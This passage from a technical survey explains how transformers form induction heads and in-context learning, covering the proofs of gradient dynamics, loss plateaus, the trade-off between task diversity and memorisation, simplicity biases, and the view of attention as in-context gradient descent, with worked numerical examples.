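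Simulations matched the quadratic growth. The proof assumes that only these three numbers can change and that the model must always recall the last pair. *Birth of a Transformer* derives the same learning order, from the output down to the first layer, for different data. Its texts contain "trigger" tokens. The same token follows a given trigger throughout a text, but that token changes from one text to the next. In a simplified setting, three gradient steps are enough to build the circuit. The first changes the second head's output-value circuit, the second its query-key circuit, and the third the first head's query-key circuit.

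The quadratic law doesn't carry over directly to language models, since Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads formed in fewer steps when contexts were longer. One likely reason is that the model in the proof is trained on only one prediction per text, while a language model is trained on one at every position and has more repeats to learn from in longer texts.

### How the first layer finds the right position

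*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) explains why the first head learns to attend to the previous token rather than an earlier one. It covers a broader class of sequences, in which each position depends on at most one earlier position, its "parent". In a Markov chain, where each token depends only on the one before it, the parent is the previous position. In a list of items and labels, the parent of each label is its item. The pattern of parents is the same in every text, but the transition probabilities $\pi$ are new each time. A model can therefore store the pattern in its weights but has to estimate the probabilities from the context.

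The second layer starts with a weak preference for matching equal tokens. Suppose the first head attends from position $i$ to position $j$, and the token at $j$ equals the final token of the text. The second head then attends a little more to $i$ and copies the token there, $s_i$. This helps if $s_i$ is a likely successor of $s_j$. Nichani and colleagues prove that, apart from a common factor and a small error, the gradient favours the link from $i$ to $j$ in proportion to

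$$g_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi(s_i\mid s_j)}{\mu(s_i)}\right]-1,$$

where $\mu(s_i)$ is the long-run frequency of that token. When $j$ is the parent of $i$, this quantity equals their $\chi^2$ mutual information, a measure of how far two variables are from being independent. A theorem called the data processing inequality states that information can only shrink as it passes along a chain. A more distant position influences $i$ only through the parent, so it can't be more informative than the parent. The parent therefore has the largest gradient.

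For example, suppose the vocabulary has three tokens and each token has a usual successor in each text, with all six one-to-one assignments equally likely. The usual successor comes next 80% of the time, and each of the other two tokens comes next 10% of the time. All tokens are equally common, so $\mu=1/3$. One step back, the ratio in the formula is 2.4 with probability 0.8 and 0.3 with probability 0.2, which averages 1.98.

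| Steps back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g$ | 0 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The score for the previous token grows fastest and keeps growing until the softmax gives that token nearly all the weight. By the end of the first stage of training, the first layer's attention pattern is a copy of the dependency graph. A second stage strengthens the matching in the second layer, and the loss approaches its minimum as texts get longer. The trained model also predicts well on transition probabilities unlike those it trained on, provided none is too small, so it has learned a procedure for estimating probabilities rather than a table of them.

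The theorem requires texts much longer than the vocabulary size. No transition may have a probability close to zero, neighbouring tokens must really depend on each other, and no token may be special on average over texts. The proof also fixes most of the weights and trains the first layer to completion before the second, the reverse of the order in the other two studies. This works only because the second layer starts out with the right kind of match. The order of the layers in these proofs is partly the researchers' choice.

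In experiments with fewer restrictions, Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models in which every part of the attention matrices could change, in one case on texts of 20 tokens with a vocabulary of 10. The parts predicted by the theory grew, and the rest stayed small. When each position had two or three parents, each head attended to a different parent. Nobody has proved this last result, because a proof would have to show how heads that start out alike become different.

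### From single tokens to pairs

These derivations suggest that a model should learn to identify which tokens are in the context before it learns how to choose between them. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) observed this directly in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains with two or three possible tokens and new transition probabilities for every text. Throughout training, they compared the models' predictions with those of three simple strategies.

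If the text so far is "b b b b a a a b b a", the three strategies give the following probabilities that "a" comes next.

| Strategy | Calculation | Probability of "a" |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 1 of 2 tokens | 0.5 |
| Single-token counts | 4 of 10 tokens so far are "a" | 0.4 |
| Pair counts | "a" followed "a" in 2 of 3 cases; add 1 to each token's count | 3/5 = 0.6 |

The models began with uniform guesses and moved quickly to single-token counts. After a long period with little improvement, they switched abruptly to pair counts, a nearly optimal strategy. In the smoothing formula of D'Angelo and colleagues, this switch is a move from $\beta=0$ to a large $\beta$. One-layer models never made the switch. When each token depended on the previous two, models with three heads per layer went through four stages, ending with counts of triples.

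Edelman and colleagues also calculated the first two gradient steps for a simplified model with two tokens and no softmax. After the first step, the second layer already favours matches between equal tokens, but the first layer mostly favours the current position. The previous position becomes the strongest only after the second step. During these steps, the first layer also starts to favour positions three or five steps back, though only one step back is useful. The table of $g$ shows a trace of this pattern, with 0.24 at three steps and 0 at two. With only two tokens, the value at four steps would also be 0. Real transformers showed the same preference shortly before their loss dropped, which is good evidence that the calculation describes what happens in them.

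At least in this task, learning the simpler single-token solution seems to delay learning the better one, which uses pair counts. When the researchers trained models on chains where single-token counts don't help predict the next token, the models learned pair counts much faster, even when tested on the original chains.

### Why the loss stays flat

A model that uses only single-token counts makes large errors but can still have a zero gradient, because errors produce a gradient only if some small change in the weights would reduce them on average. Suppose a long text contains only "a" and "b". "a" makes up 40% of it, and follows "a" 60% of the time but "b" only 26.7% of the time. A model that always gives "a" a probability of 0.4 is 0.2 too low after "a" and 0.133 too high after "b". Weighted by how often each case occurs, these errors are $0.4\times0.2=0.08$ and $0.6\times0.133=0.08$, so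 they cancel. If no small change in the weights can make the prediction depend on the current token, the gradient is zero.

Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, prove that this happens at every intermediate stage. They study sequences in which each token depends on the previous $n-1$, and write down weights for a two-layer model that counts shorter sequences of $k$ tokens. With these weights, a first-layer head that would fetch an older token writes nothing, and the second layer doesn't read from the place where it would write. Changing either one alone has no effect, because the head must write something and the second layer must read it.

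The gradient vanishes only for infinitely long texts and infinitely large weights, so Varre and colleagues call these solutions "near-stationary". In practice, leftover gradients, the curvature of the loss and the randomness of training samples eventually move the model away from them. Varre and colleagues trained a model with two first-layer heads on 32-token texts in which each token depended on the previous two. At first both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau both attended to the previous token, until one of them switched to the token two steps back and the loss dropped again. The theorem explains why plateaus exist, but it doesn't predict how long they last or which way the model leaves them.

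### Which parts must be in place before the loss drops

The length of a plateau depends on how many parts must improve together. If the strength of a circuit is the product of the strengths of its parts, each part's gradient contains the product of all the others. With three parts, the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-abc)^2,\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=bc\,(1-abc).$$

If all three start at 0.01, the gradient for $a$ is about 0.0001, whereas with $b=c=1$ it would be 0.99. The remaining parts need the following times to reach 0.5, measured as the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

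| Parts still to learn | Time |
|---|---|
| Three | 98 |
| Two | 4.1 |
| One | 0.7 |

With only one part left, the loss falls smoothly from the start. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) used a version of this model with vectors to find the parts of a real circuit. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of handwritten characters. Each sequence had two labeled characters, followed by a third that showed one of the two again. The models first reached a plateau where they gave equal probability to the two labels in the context, much as the model in the three-token example does after one step. Later the loss dropped abruptly to near zero. The trained models also handled characters they had not seen in training.

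The researchers then repeated the training while "clamping" some of the computations, replacing their results at every step with those of a finished circuit.

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
| Where the previous-token head attends | What it copies, matching, final copying | Much the same |
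| The whole previous-token head | Matching, final copying | A drop over about 75,000 steps |
| Final copying | Previous-token head, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token head and final copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| Previous-token head and matching | Final copying | Smooth |

The circuit therefore has three main parts, which fetch the previous token, match it with the current one and copy the result to the output. Earlier accounts of the phase change concentrated on fetching and matching, and treated copying as easy. The three-part division also explains why in-context learning appeared earlier when Olsson and colleagues mixed neighbouring keys, since the mixing already supplies the first part.

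The matching and copying parts of the circuit depend on different features of the data. Adding more kinds of characters slowed the learning of matching but not of copying, and adding more labels did the reverse. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models for the same reason, though they did not test this.

Several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads in the same model. Any one of the eight could learn the task if the others were off throughout training, but it took longer. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by only about 1%, although that head alone could reach 98%. Tests that remove a single head can therefore greatly understate how much induction heads contribute. This may be why removing the best induction head had so little effect on the GPT-2 models in *Reading Without a Reader*.

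### An abrupt change within one layer

Dependence between parts may not be the only cause of abruptness. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, study the previous-token head alone, in a model with a single attention layer. Their Bayesian theory starts from a probability distribution over possible weights and calculates the most probable attention pattern given $P$ training texts. They summarise the pattern with two numbers, the strength of uniform attention and the strength of attention to the previous token.

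With ordinary softmax attention, the theory predicts two attention patterns that are each more probable than any similar pattern. One is nearly uniform, and the other attends mainly to the previous token. As $P$ grows, the second becomes more probable than the first, so the most probable pattern jumps from one to the other without passing through the patterns in between. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition. If the scores are used directly as weights, without a softmax, uniform attention appears first and then gradually changes into attention to the previous token.

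Experiments agreed with both predictions. In the main comparison, the softmax model's loss dropped sharply at about 300 training texts, both when the researchers sampled weights from the Bayesian distribution and when they trained in the standard way. Lavie and colleagues show that the softmax alone can make one part of the circuit appear abruptly. Singh and colleagues' smooth curves were for matching and final copying, so they don't contradict this. However, the transition occurs as the amount of data increases, not as training proceeds. The model also received the shifted text as its target, whereas a language model has to learn that shifting is useful.

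### Why the result is a rule and not a table

In the three-token example, $W$ had nine entries but only two different values. Renaming the tokens only reorders the six texts, so their average gradient treats all tokens alike. The diagonal entries must therefore all be equal, and so must the off-diagonal entries. The same holds for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Gradient descent can't build a separate entry for "Ada Gigamuru" from data in which all names are interchangeable.

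*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* proves a stronger version for its task, where even rotating all the item vectors leaves the data statistically unchanged. If the weights start at zero, 19 numbers describe the whole model throughout training, whatever its size. A model with vectors of length 64, for example, has 114,688 weights. Ordinary training on random samples produced the predicted structure, apart from some noise. Of the 19 numbers, only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ became large, and holding the other 16 at zero made the induction head form slightly faster.

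Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, extend the argument to models with any number of layers and heads. Their tasks require predicting a token from several short blocks of earlier tokens, and include copying after a match on several tokens and chains of look-ups in which each result is the next query. If a model's weights start as combinations of elementary operations such as "same token", "associated token" and "previous position", they keep that form under gradient descent.

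Experiments suggest that a model with random weights will move towards such combinations, but this proof doesn't show that it will. The theory also predicts that when several circuits could solve a task, the initial weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the regions of initial weights that lead to each circuit. This could explain why Fittschen and colleagues found induction heads in different places in different training runs. Musat and colleagues also use the elementary operations to automatically detect which circuits a trained model contains.

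In real text, tokens are not interchangeable. "Los" comes before "Angeles" in many documents, so the average gradient contains a separate entry for that pair. The symmetry argument explains why a general rule forms from names that change between texts, but fixed associations can form alongside that rule and compete with it.

### From the proofs to real training

The proofs simplify the transformer. Most merge the query and key matrices into one, and several give each head's output its own slot, whereas a real residual stream adds all outputs together. The two-layer derivations also leave out feed-forward layers, but in the models Fittschen and colleagues studied, the previous-token head relied on a nearly constant vector from the first feed-forward layer. The theories don't need this vector because they supply position separately.

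Most of the proofs also use the exact average gradient over all possible texts, and they often train the model in stages or change only a few chosen weights. Singh and colleagues avoided this restriction but had to rely on experiments instead of proofs. The mathematics is easiest for very long texts, and Varre and colleagues note that for shorter ones it is unclear which estimator transformers learn, even by the end of training. Real induction heads also match on several recent tokens and read from several first-layer heads, which only some of the theories allow.

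The settings these theories study differ from real language modelling most in their data. Nearly all their sequences have new associations in every text, so the model can't memorise pairs and can predict well only by copying or counting. In web text, many other things also improve prediction. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to natural language. The theories do explain why induction heads in language models need repetition in the text and why they appear abruptly. They don't yet predict how many training steps a language model needs to form these heads. The best guide to that is still the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted to their training runs.

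## Why training settles on a rule or on a shortcut

Many different weight settings predict the same training text equally well but give different answers on new text. If a model ends up with a general rule, something besides the training loss must have favoured it. Researchers have proposed three explanations: varied data favour rules over shortcuts, training tends towards simple solutions, and a model can learn a rule in parts that each lower the loss.

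### Varied data weaken a shortcut

A general rule uses the same weights in every case, so every training example strengthens it. A shortcut that works in only one kind of case gains strength only from examples of that kind. If the cases are varied enough, the rule should become stronger than any of the shortcuts.

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, tested this argument on a copying task that also has a positional solution. Each training text has $\ell$ filler tokens, a trigger token, an answer, $\ell$ more filler tokens and the trigger again. In "x x x t o x x x t", for example, $\ell=3$ and the model must predict "o". It can find the earlier "t" and copy the token after it, as an induction head does, or it can learn that position 9 should read from position 5. The two stretches of filler are equally long in training, so both solutions are always right.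 But in the test text "x t o x x x x x t", the answer is at position 3, and only the copying rule finds it.

Their theory covers a one-layer transformer whose vectors already record the previous token, trained with one large gradient step on each of two matrices. The step on the query-key matrix adds both solutions. If a share $q_\ell$ of the texts has filler length $\ell$, those texts strengthen their own positional link roughly in proportion to $q_\ell/\ell$. Texts of every length strengthen the same match between trigger tokens. The strongest positional link therefore compares with the copying rule as

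$$R=\frac{\max_\ell\,(q_\ell/\ell)}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}.$$

| Filler lengths in training, all equally common | $R$ |
|---|---|
| 3 only | 1 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.27 |
| 3 to 15 | 0.18 |
| 20 to 25 | 0.19 |

Kawata and colleagues prove that the model copies correctly at every spacing that fits within its maximum length if $R$ is low enough, and fails at some of them if $R$ is too high. Longer texts help even without more variety, as the second and fourth rows show.

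The critical value of $R$ is inversely proportional to the number of different trigger tokens, because the model has to learn each trigger's match separately. Varied triggers therefore weaken the copying rule, even though varied spacing favours it by weakening the shortcut.

The proof covers only the first steps of training, and the model has half of the copying circuit built in. Kawata and colleagues also trained all the weights of a three-layer transformer in the usual way. With more varied spacing, this model also copied correctly more often and made fewer positional errors, though the change was more gradual.

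### The task-diversity threshold

The same question arises when a model can either store the tasks in its training data or learn a method for new ones. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used the regression task described earlier, with up to 16 pairs of a vector $x$ and a number $y$ in each prompt. The hidden weights $w$ define the task, and only $M$ different tasks occurred in training. A model can store all $M$ and average them according to how well each fits the prompt. It can also use ridge regression, which estimates $w$ from the prompt alone:

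$$\hat w=(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2I)^{-1}X^{\top}y.$$

Here the rows of $X$ are the example vectors and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise.

Suppose $w$ is a single number, the stored tasks are 1 and 3, and a new task has $w=2$. Let every example have $x=1$, and let $\sigma^2$ be 0.25, the value in the experiments. After one example with $y=2.2$, the stored tasks give an estimate of 2.66 and ridge regression gives 1.76. After 16 examples that average 2.05, ridge regression gives 2.02, but the estimate from the stored tasks has moved further from 2, to 3.00, because almost all the weight is now on task 3.

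With up to about 64 tasks, the trained transformers behaved as if they had stored the tasks in a table. With more tasks, they began to do better on new ones than any such table could. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training examples per task moved the model towards the table, and above it they moved the model towards ridge regression. The move towards ridge regression is surprising because the table has the lowest possible training loss for any finite number of tasks. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold, while more layers or wider vectors raised it.

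In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) investigated what sets such thresholds. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ fixed Markov chains with ten states each. The models used four strategies that Core Francisco Park and colleagues had described. These strategies combine two choices: a model can count single tokens or pairs, and it can predict directly from the counts or use them to recognise a stored chain.

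Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds with different causes. The first, at about 94 chains, depends on which of two circuits develops faster. With fewer chains, the circuit that recognises stored chains gets ahead before an induction head can form. The circuit that predicts better contributes more to the prediction and so receives more of the gradient, which tends to widen an early lead. With more chains, memorising takes longer, but the induction head still forms in about the same time. At 94 chains, models that differed only in their random starting weights either formed the head early or didn't form it at all during the experiment.

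Two interventions support this explanation. Slowing the growth of attention to the previous token roughly doubled the threshold, and identifying the current chain for the model raised it tenfold.

The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, seems to depend on capacity. Between the two thresholds, models generalise first and later switch to relying on stored chains. The delay before this switch grows so steeply with $K$ that the fitted curve becomes infinite near 7,000, so that figure is an extrapolation. A simplified model suggests that capacity is limited by the length of the vector that identifies a chain and the power of the feed-forward layer that decodes it. Removing one hidden layer from that decoder lowered the threshold tenfold. Raventós and colleagues found higher thresholds in larger models, which fits this explanation.

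### A preference for simple solutions

The argument from simplicity has three premises: a short procedure predicts the data, training is more likely to produce it than a long table that fits equally well, and the short procedure also works on new cases. Description length makes the first premise precise. The second is the hardest to defend, because the training loss contains no term for the length of the procedure.

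*Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay Zach Furman posted on LessWrong in January 2026, proposes that deep learning succeeds by searching for simple programs that explain the data, much as Solomonoff induction would with unlimited computation. Furman introduces the idea with a remark by Dan Selsam, who answered "Compression" when Sam Altman asked why unsupervised learning works. Furman defines a program as a solution composed of simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. Without the limit on inputs, a single piece could be a lookup table for the whole problem.

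One of his main examples is "grokking", in which a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did no better than chance on the others. Much later, its accuracy on the other pairs jumped to nearly 100%.

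Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network places the numbers around circles and adds them by adding angles. Its score for each possible answer $c$ to $a+b$ combines terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

for a few values of $k$. All the terms equal 1 at the right answer and partly cancel at the others.

The table already fitted the training pairs, so a better fit can't explain the switch. Furman attributes the switch to weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but says it is unclear how far this explanation applies beyond the example.

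Furman also points to an experiment in which the same image network could learn either real labels or random ones. It generalised only from the real labels, so the network's capacity alone doesn't determine what it learns. His explanation is that a short program exists for the real labels but not for the random ones. That is consistent with a preference for simplicity but doesn't show where the preference comes from.

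Furman admits two gaps in the hypothesis. The first, which he calls the representation problem, is that programs are discrete but weights vary continuously. Weights that implement one program can change gradually into weights that implement another, and nobody has defined where the first program ends and the second begins. The second gap is the search problem. Known methods for approximating Solomonoff induction take exponential time, and it isn't clear how training could find short programs so much faster by taking small local steps.

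He hopes that singular learning theory can help with both. AXRP's episode *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) introduces it as a theory of Bayesian statistics broad enough to cover deep neural networks. The theory studies directions in which the weights can change without changing what the network does. For example, a model that predicts $abx$ when the right answer is always 0 has a loss proportional to $(ab)^2$. If $a$ is 0, $b$ can take any value without changing the output. When both weights lie between −1 and 1, $(ab)^2$ is below 0.0001 for 5.6% of the settings. For a loss with an ordinary minimum, such as $a^2+b^2$, the share is 0.008%.

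A Bayesian learner adds up the probability of all the settings near a solution, so it favours solutions that leave many weights free. After $n$ examples, the logarithm of a solution's total probability is approximately

$$-nL-\lambda\log n,$$

where $L$ is its average loss and $\lambda$ is lower when more directions are free. A network that solves a task with few of its parts leaves the others free to vary, which gives simple solutions an advantage.

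This result concerns Bayesian learning and doesn't automatically apply to gradient descent. In a comment on his essay, Furman agrees that networks are strongly biased towards simple functions for reasons of this kind, but warns that if "simple" only means "produced by many weight settings", the claim that most weight settings produce simple functions is true by definition. The theory needs a separate measure of simplicity, such as program length, to explain anything.

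### Different weights, the same computation

If training converges on the shortest program, separate runs should find the same one. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, looked for a small set of directions in a model's vectors that is sufficient and necessary for a task. Keeping only this "core" must preserve accuracy, and removing it must reduce accuracy to about chance.

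Three one-layer transformers, trained on the same four-state Markov chain from different random weights, learned almost unrelated weights. But each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional vectors. The cores pointed in nearly perpendicular directions, but a linear change of coordinates matched them with a correlation of about 0.99. In each core, a fitted linear map also recovered the eigenvalues of the true transition matrix.

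This is good evidence that different weights can implement the same computation, but weak evidence that training led to that computation in preference to an alternative. To predict such a chain, a model only has to tell four current states apart, and four points span at most three dimensions around their average, so any accurate model might have a core like this.

Another of Schiffman's findings complicates the argument from simplicity. Small transformers that learned addition modulo 53 had cores of about 15 dimensions soon after they generalised, but the cores grew to about 50 dimensions with continued weight decay. One rotation around a circle is enough for this task, yet the models used nearly all 26 possible rotations. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the models had generalised, the cores stayed compact.

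Weight decay penalises the squares of the weights, so spreading the same total strength across more rotations lowers the penalty. If one rotation supplies a total strength of 1, the penalty is $1^2=1$. If two equally useful rotations each supply half, it is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$, and with 26 it is about 0.04. Weight decay can therefore help a model abandon a table for a general method and then fill the model with redundant copies of that method, so favouring small weights doesn't necessarily favour short programs.

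Schiffman extended the search to six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction controlled whether a verb was singular or plural. In one model given "The key next to the cabinets", reversing this direction lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. The models therefore share a variable, but they may calculate its value differently.

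### Rules that a model can learn in parts

The third explanation is that gradient descent proceeds by small improvements, so it finds a procedure with several parts most easily if the unfinished procedure already lowers the loss. The copying circuit meets this condition because a head that copies any token from the context lowers the loss even before it can select the right one.

Gibson and colleagues found that even the plateau before the induction head forms has a slight slope. In their sequences, the next state matches the one before the current state slightly more often than chance. This correlation favours attention to the previous token, although the finished circuit doesn't use it. As their theory predicted, when they removed the correlation by redrawing the second-to-last token, attention to the previous token grew with the square of training time instead of in direct proportion to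 it.

Parity is the standard example of a rule whose parts are useless on their own. Suppose a model reads 50 random bits and must output whether the number of 1s in ten particular positions is odd or even, but is not told which positions count. Even if it has found nine of the ten, its answers are no more accurate than chance, because the last bit can still reverse the result. The parity of a whole sequence is easier in this respect, since a count of all the 1s is a useful intermediate result.

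There are about 10.3 billion ways to choose ten positions out of 50. For random bits, the answers for different choices are uncorrelated, so no weight's gradient can match many of them at once. Averaged over all the choices, the squared correlation between the gradient's signal and the right answer is at most one in 10.3 billion. The typical correlation is so small, about 0.00001 or less, that averaging away the noise takes on the order of ten billion examples.

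Easier examples can restore the signal. If only 10% of the bits are 1s, each of the ten relevant bits has a correlation of about 0.08 with the answer, while the other bits have none. A few thousand examples are enough to identify the ten positions. Once the model has found them, training can continue on evenly mixed bits.

Written steps help in a different way, by dividing the search into smaller ones. If the training text gives the running result after each relevant bit, the model needs to find only one new position at a time, from at most 50 candidates. It then makes ten small searches instead of one search among 10.3 billion sets of positions. In the experiment by Huang, Liang and Yang, the transformer that solved parity by writing down intermediate results relied on the same division into steps.

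### A rule with one case missing

Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, tested whether a model can work out a case that the training data never show directly. The task was a cellular automaton that applies XOR to each cell and its two neighbours, so the cell's next state is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Three cells can be combined in eight ways, and Gray hid the result for one of these cases throughout training. If the hidden case is 011, for example, the other seven are as follows.

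| Cells | Next state | Cells that differ from 011 |
|---|---|---|
| 001, 010, 111 | 1 | 1 |
| 000, 101, 110 | 0 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |

The right answer for 011 is 0, but all its nearest neighbours give 1. Gray proves that no vote among the known cases gets the answer right if closer cases count at least as much as distant ones. The methods that predicted from the similarity of the input cells all scored 0% on the hidden case.

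A two-layer transformer could still learn the missing result because it predicted several rows in succession, each from its previous prediction. If it got that result wrong, the next row also had errors, some in places where training checked the answer. With two rows, the visible results determined the missing one. In a related task with a more complex rule, models that predicted only one row did no better than guessing the more common answer.

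Gray counts 47 of 60 runs as successes. Some of these runs recovered the XOR rule only partly, since accuracy on the hidden case averaged 71.5% over all 60 runs. The closer analysis covers six runs that reached at least 95%. Only 8 of 80 runs succeeded with 50 passes through the data instead of 220.

The experiment refutes the claim that transformers can only interpolate between similar known cases. It is weaker evidence that the model learned a procedure, because a complete XOR table has only eight entries. Gray fitted a formula to two perfect models and found the interactions between cells that XOR requires, but any correct table of the eight cases gives the same formula. The model could instead have learned a table, with the indirect signal filling in the last entry.

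In a second task, the model had to identify and apply two operations on whole numbers, with one of the 49 pairs missing from training. Accuracy averaged 41.8% across all choices of missing pair, compared with 4.3% for the best similarity method. In the four cases Gray examined closely, training without the intermediate steps lowered accuracy considerably, in one case from 73% to 29%. A memorised list of pairs isn't enough for this task, so the result is better evidence that the model had learned reusable parts.

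### Solutions that fade

A model that has learned a general rule doesn't always keep it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, repeated the earlier experiments with handwritten characters but trained for up to 50 million steps instead of 500,000. The context always contained the right label, and the model first learned to use it. But it gradually lost this ability as it memorised the labels, while the training loss continued to fall.

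This is the reverse of grokking, and it is evidence that training does not always end at the more general solution. Deeper models lost the ability too. Using more kinds of characters slowed the decline, and a moderate penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derive when such a change should happen. Each of their documents contains $T$ words drawn from one of $D$ topics, and each topic is a fixed set of probabilities for $K$ words. A model can store all the topics and infer which one it is reading. It can also use a counting rule that works for any topic and gives word $a$ the probability

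$$\frac{C_a+1}{t+K}$$

if $a$ has occurred $C_a$ times among the first $t$ words. The stored topics eventually predict better, because recognising a known topic takes fewer words than estimating a new one.

The amount of training data that each solution needs depends on how many numbers the model must estimate. The counting rule is one of a family of rules with $K^2$ adjustable numbers, however many topics there are. Storing the topics takes about $DK$ numbers. The two solutions should therefore appear after roughly

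$$N_{\text{count}}=\frac{K^2}{2TG},\qquad N_{\text{store}}=\frac{DK}{T}$$

documents, where $G$ is the average reduction in loss from using the counting rule instead of guessing evenly. With 32 words and 128 tokens per document, $G$ is about 0.23.

| Topics | Counting rule appears | Stored topics take over |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 17 documents | 17 documents |
| 512 | 17 documents | 128 documents |
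| 4,096 | 17 documents | 1,024 documents |

These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates, but one-layer transformers followed both scales. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general solution must fade as the data grow, unless a limit on the model or its training prevents this. Gibson and colleagues' second threshold is such a limit, since a model can't switch to a table it has no room to store. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar division in another simplified model. With few tasks, the loss on new tasks rises while the training loss falls, and with many tasks both fall.

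*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), by Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues, describes the competition between the memorising and the general strategy as a trade-off between loss and complexity. A model's predictions mix the two strategies, in proportions that shift during training. In the simplest version, the model comes to favour the more complex strategy once its total saving in loss exceeds its extra description length. If a table saves 0.02 per token and its description is 10,000 longer in the same units, the switch comes after 500,000 tokens. If doubling the number of tasks doubles the extra length, it comes after a million. This connects the effect of task diversity with the preference for simplicity. Cagnetta and Christensen object that the account assumes a preference for low complexity and needs fitted parameters, whereas they derive the timing from the data.

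Real language models also switch back and forth between strategies. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave saved versions of OLMo3-32B prompts in which the answers to the first three sums were 1, 2 and 3. For the next sum, 68 − 60, continuing the pattern gives 4 and doing the arithmetic gives 8. The model did the arithmetic 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion training tokens, never after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% of the time after 2.21 trillion.

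Scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable during training, so general instability doesn't explain the swings. A single further training step hardly changed the model's answers, and averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the swings but didn't remove them. Wen and colleagues suggest that general circuits compete with simpler ones for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which circuits win. They measured behaviour, not circuits, so this explanation is a conjecture. Continuing "1, 2, 3" with "4" also follows a rule, which attention heads are known to carry out, so the competition in this case may be between two rules.

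## In-context learning as a learned algorithm

An induction head follows the same rule on every prompt. The strongest version of the claim about attention is that training can also produce layers that run a learning procedure. These layers would compute a rule that fits a few examples of a task in the prompt, then apply it to a new case. The weights don't change during this process, so whatever the layers learn must be in the activation vectors.

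### Learning linear functions from a prompt

The first detailed evidence came from linear regression. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million parameters on a noiseless version of the regression task described earlier (*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*). Each prompt paired 20-entry vectors $x_i$ with the numbers $y_i=w\cdot x_i$, using a new hidden weight vector $w$ for each prompt.

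Least squares, the standard method, chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error. Twenty examples determine the 20 hidden weights exactly, so least squares makes no mistakes from that point on. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering 0 has an error of 1. Memorizing the hidden weights used in training can't explain this accuracy, because even the best match among those 32 million sets of weights would give an error of about 0.2.

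The model therefore behaves like a good learner, but many methods could produce such low errors. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared a transformer's predictions with those of several textbook methods. The most informative prompts gave fewer than eight examples of a linear function with eight hidden weights. Many sets of weights then fit the examples perfectly, so methods that agree on the examples can disagree about the next case. A 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares, which here picks the smallest weights that fit. With noise added to the answers, the transformer behaved like ridge regression with the optimal penalty on large weights for that amount of noise.

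The best-matching algorithm also depended on the model's depth. Without noise, one-layer models best matched a single gradient step, though not closely. Models with two to four layers best matched ridge regression, and those with eight or more best matched least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read intermediate results from the transformer's vectors. The probes could read the sum $\sum_i y_ix_i$, which gradient descent and the regression formulas both use, starting around layer 7, and the estimated weights starting around layer 12. A person working through the formulas would calculate them in the same order. But a probe can find a quantity that the model never uses, and this study didn't change the vectors to see whether the predictions changed.

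### A gradient step in one attention layer

Akyürek and colleagues proved that a few transformer layers can carry out a gradient step on one example. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) gives a much simpler construction, in which one attention head takes a step on all the examples at once.

Suppose a small inner model predicts $w\cdot x$ and starts with $w=0$. Its loss on the $N$ examples in the prompt is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i(w\cdot x_i-y_i)^2$. One gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes $w$ to $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_ix_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x_q$ becomes

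$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i\,(x_i\cdot x_q).$$

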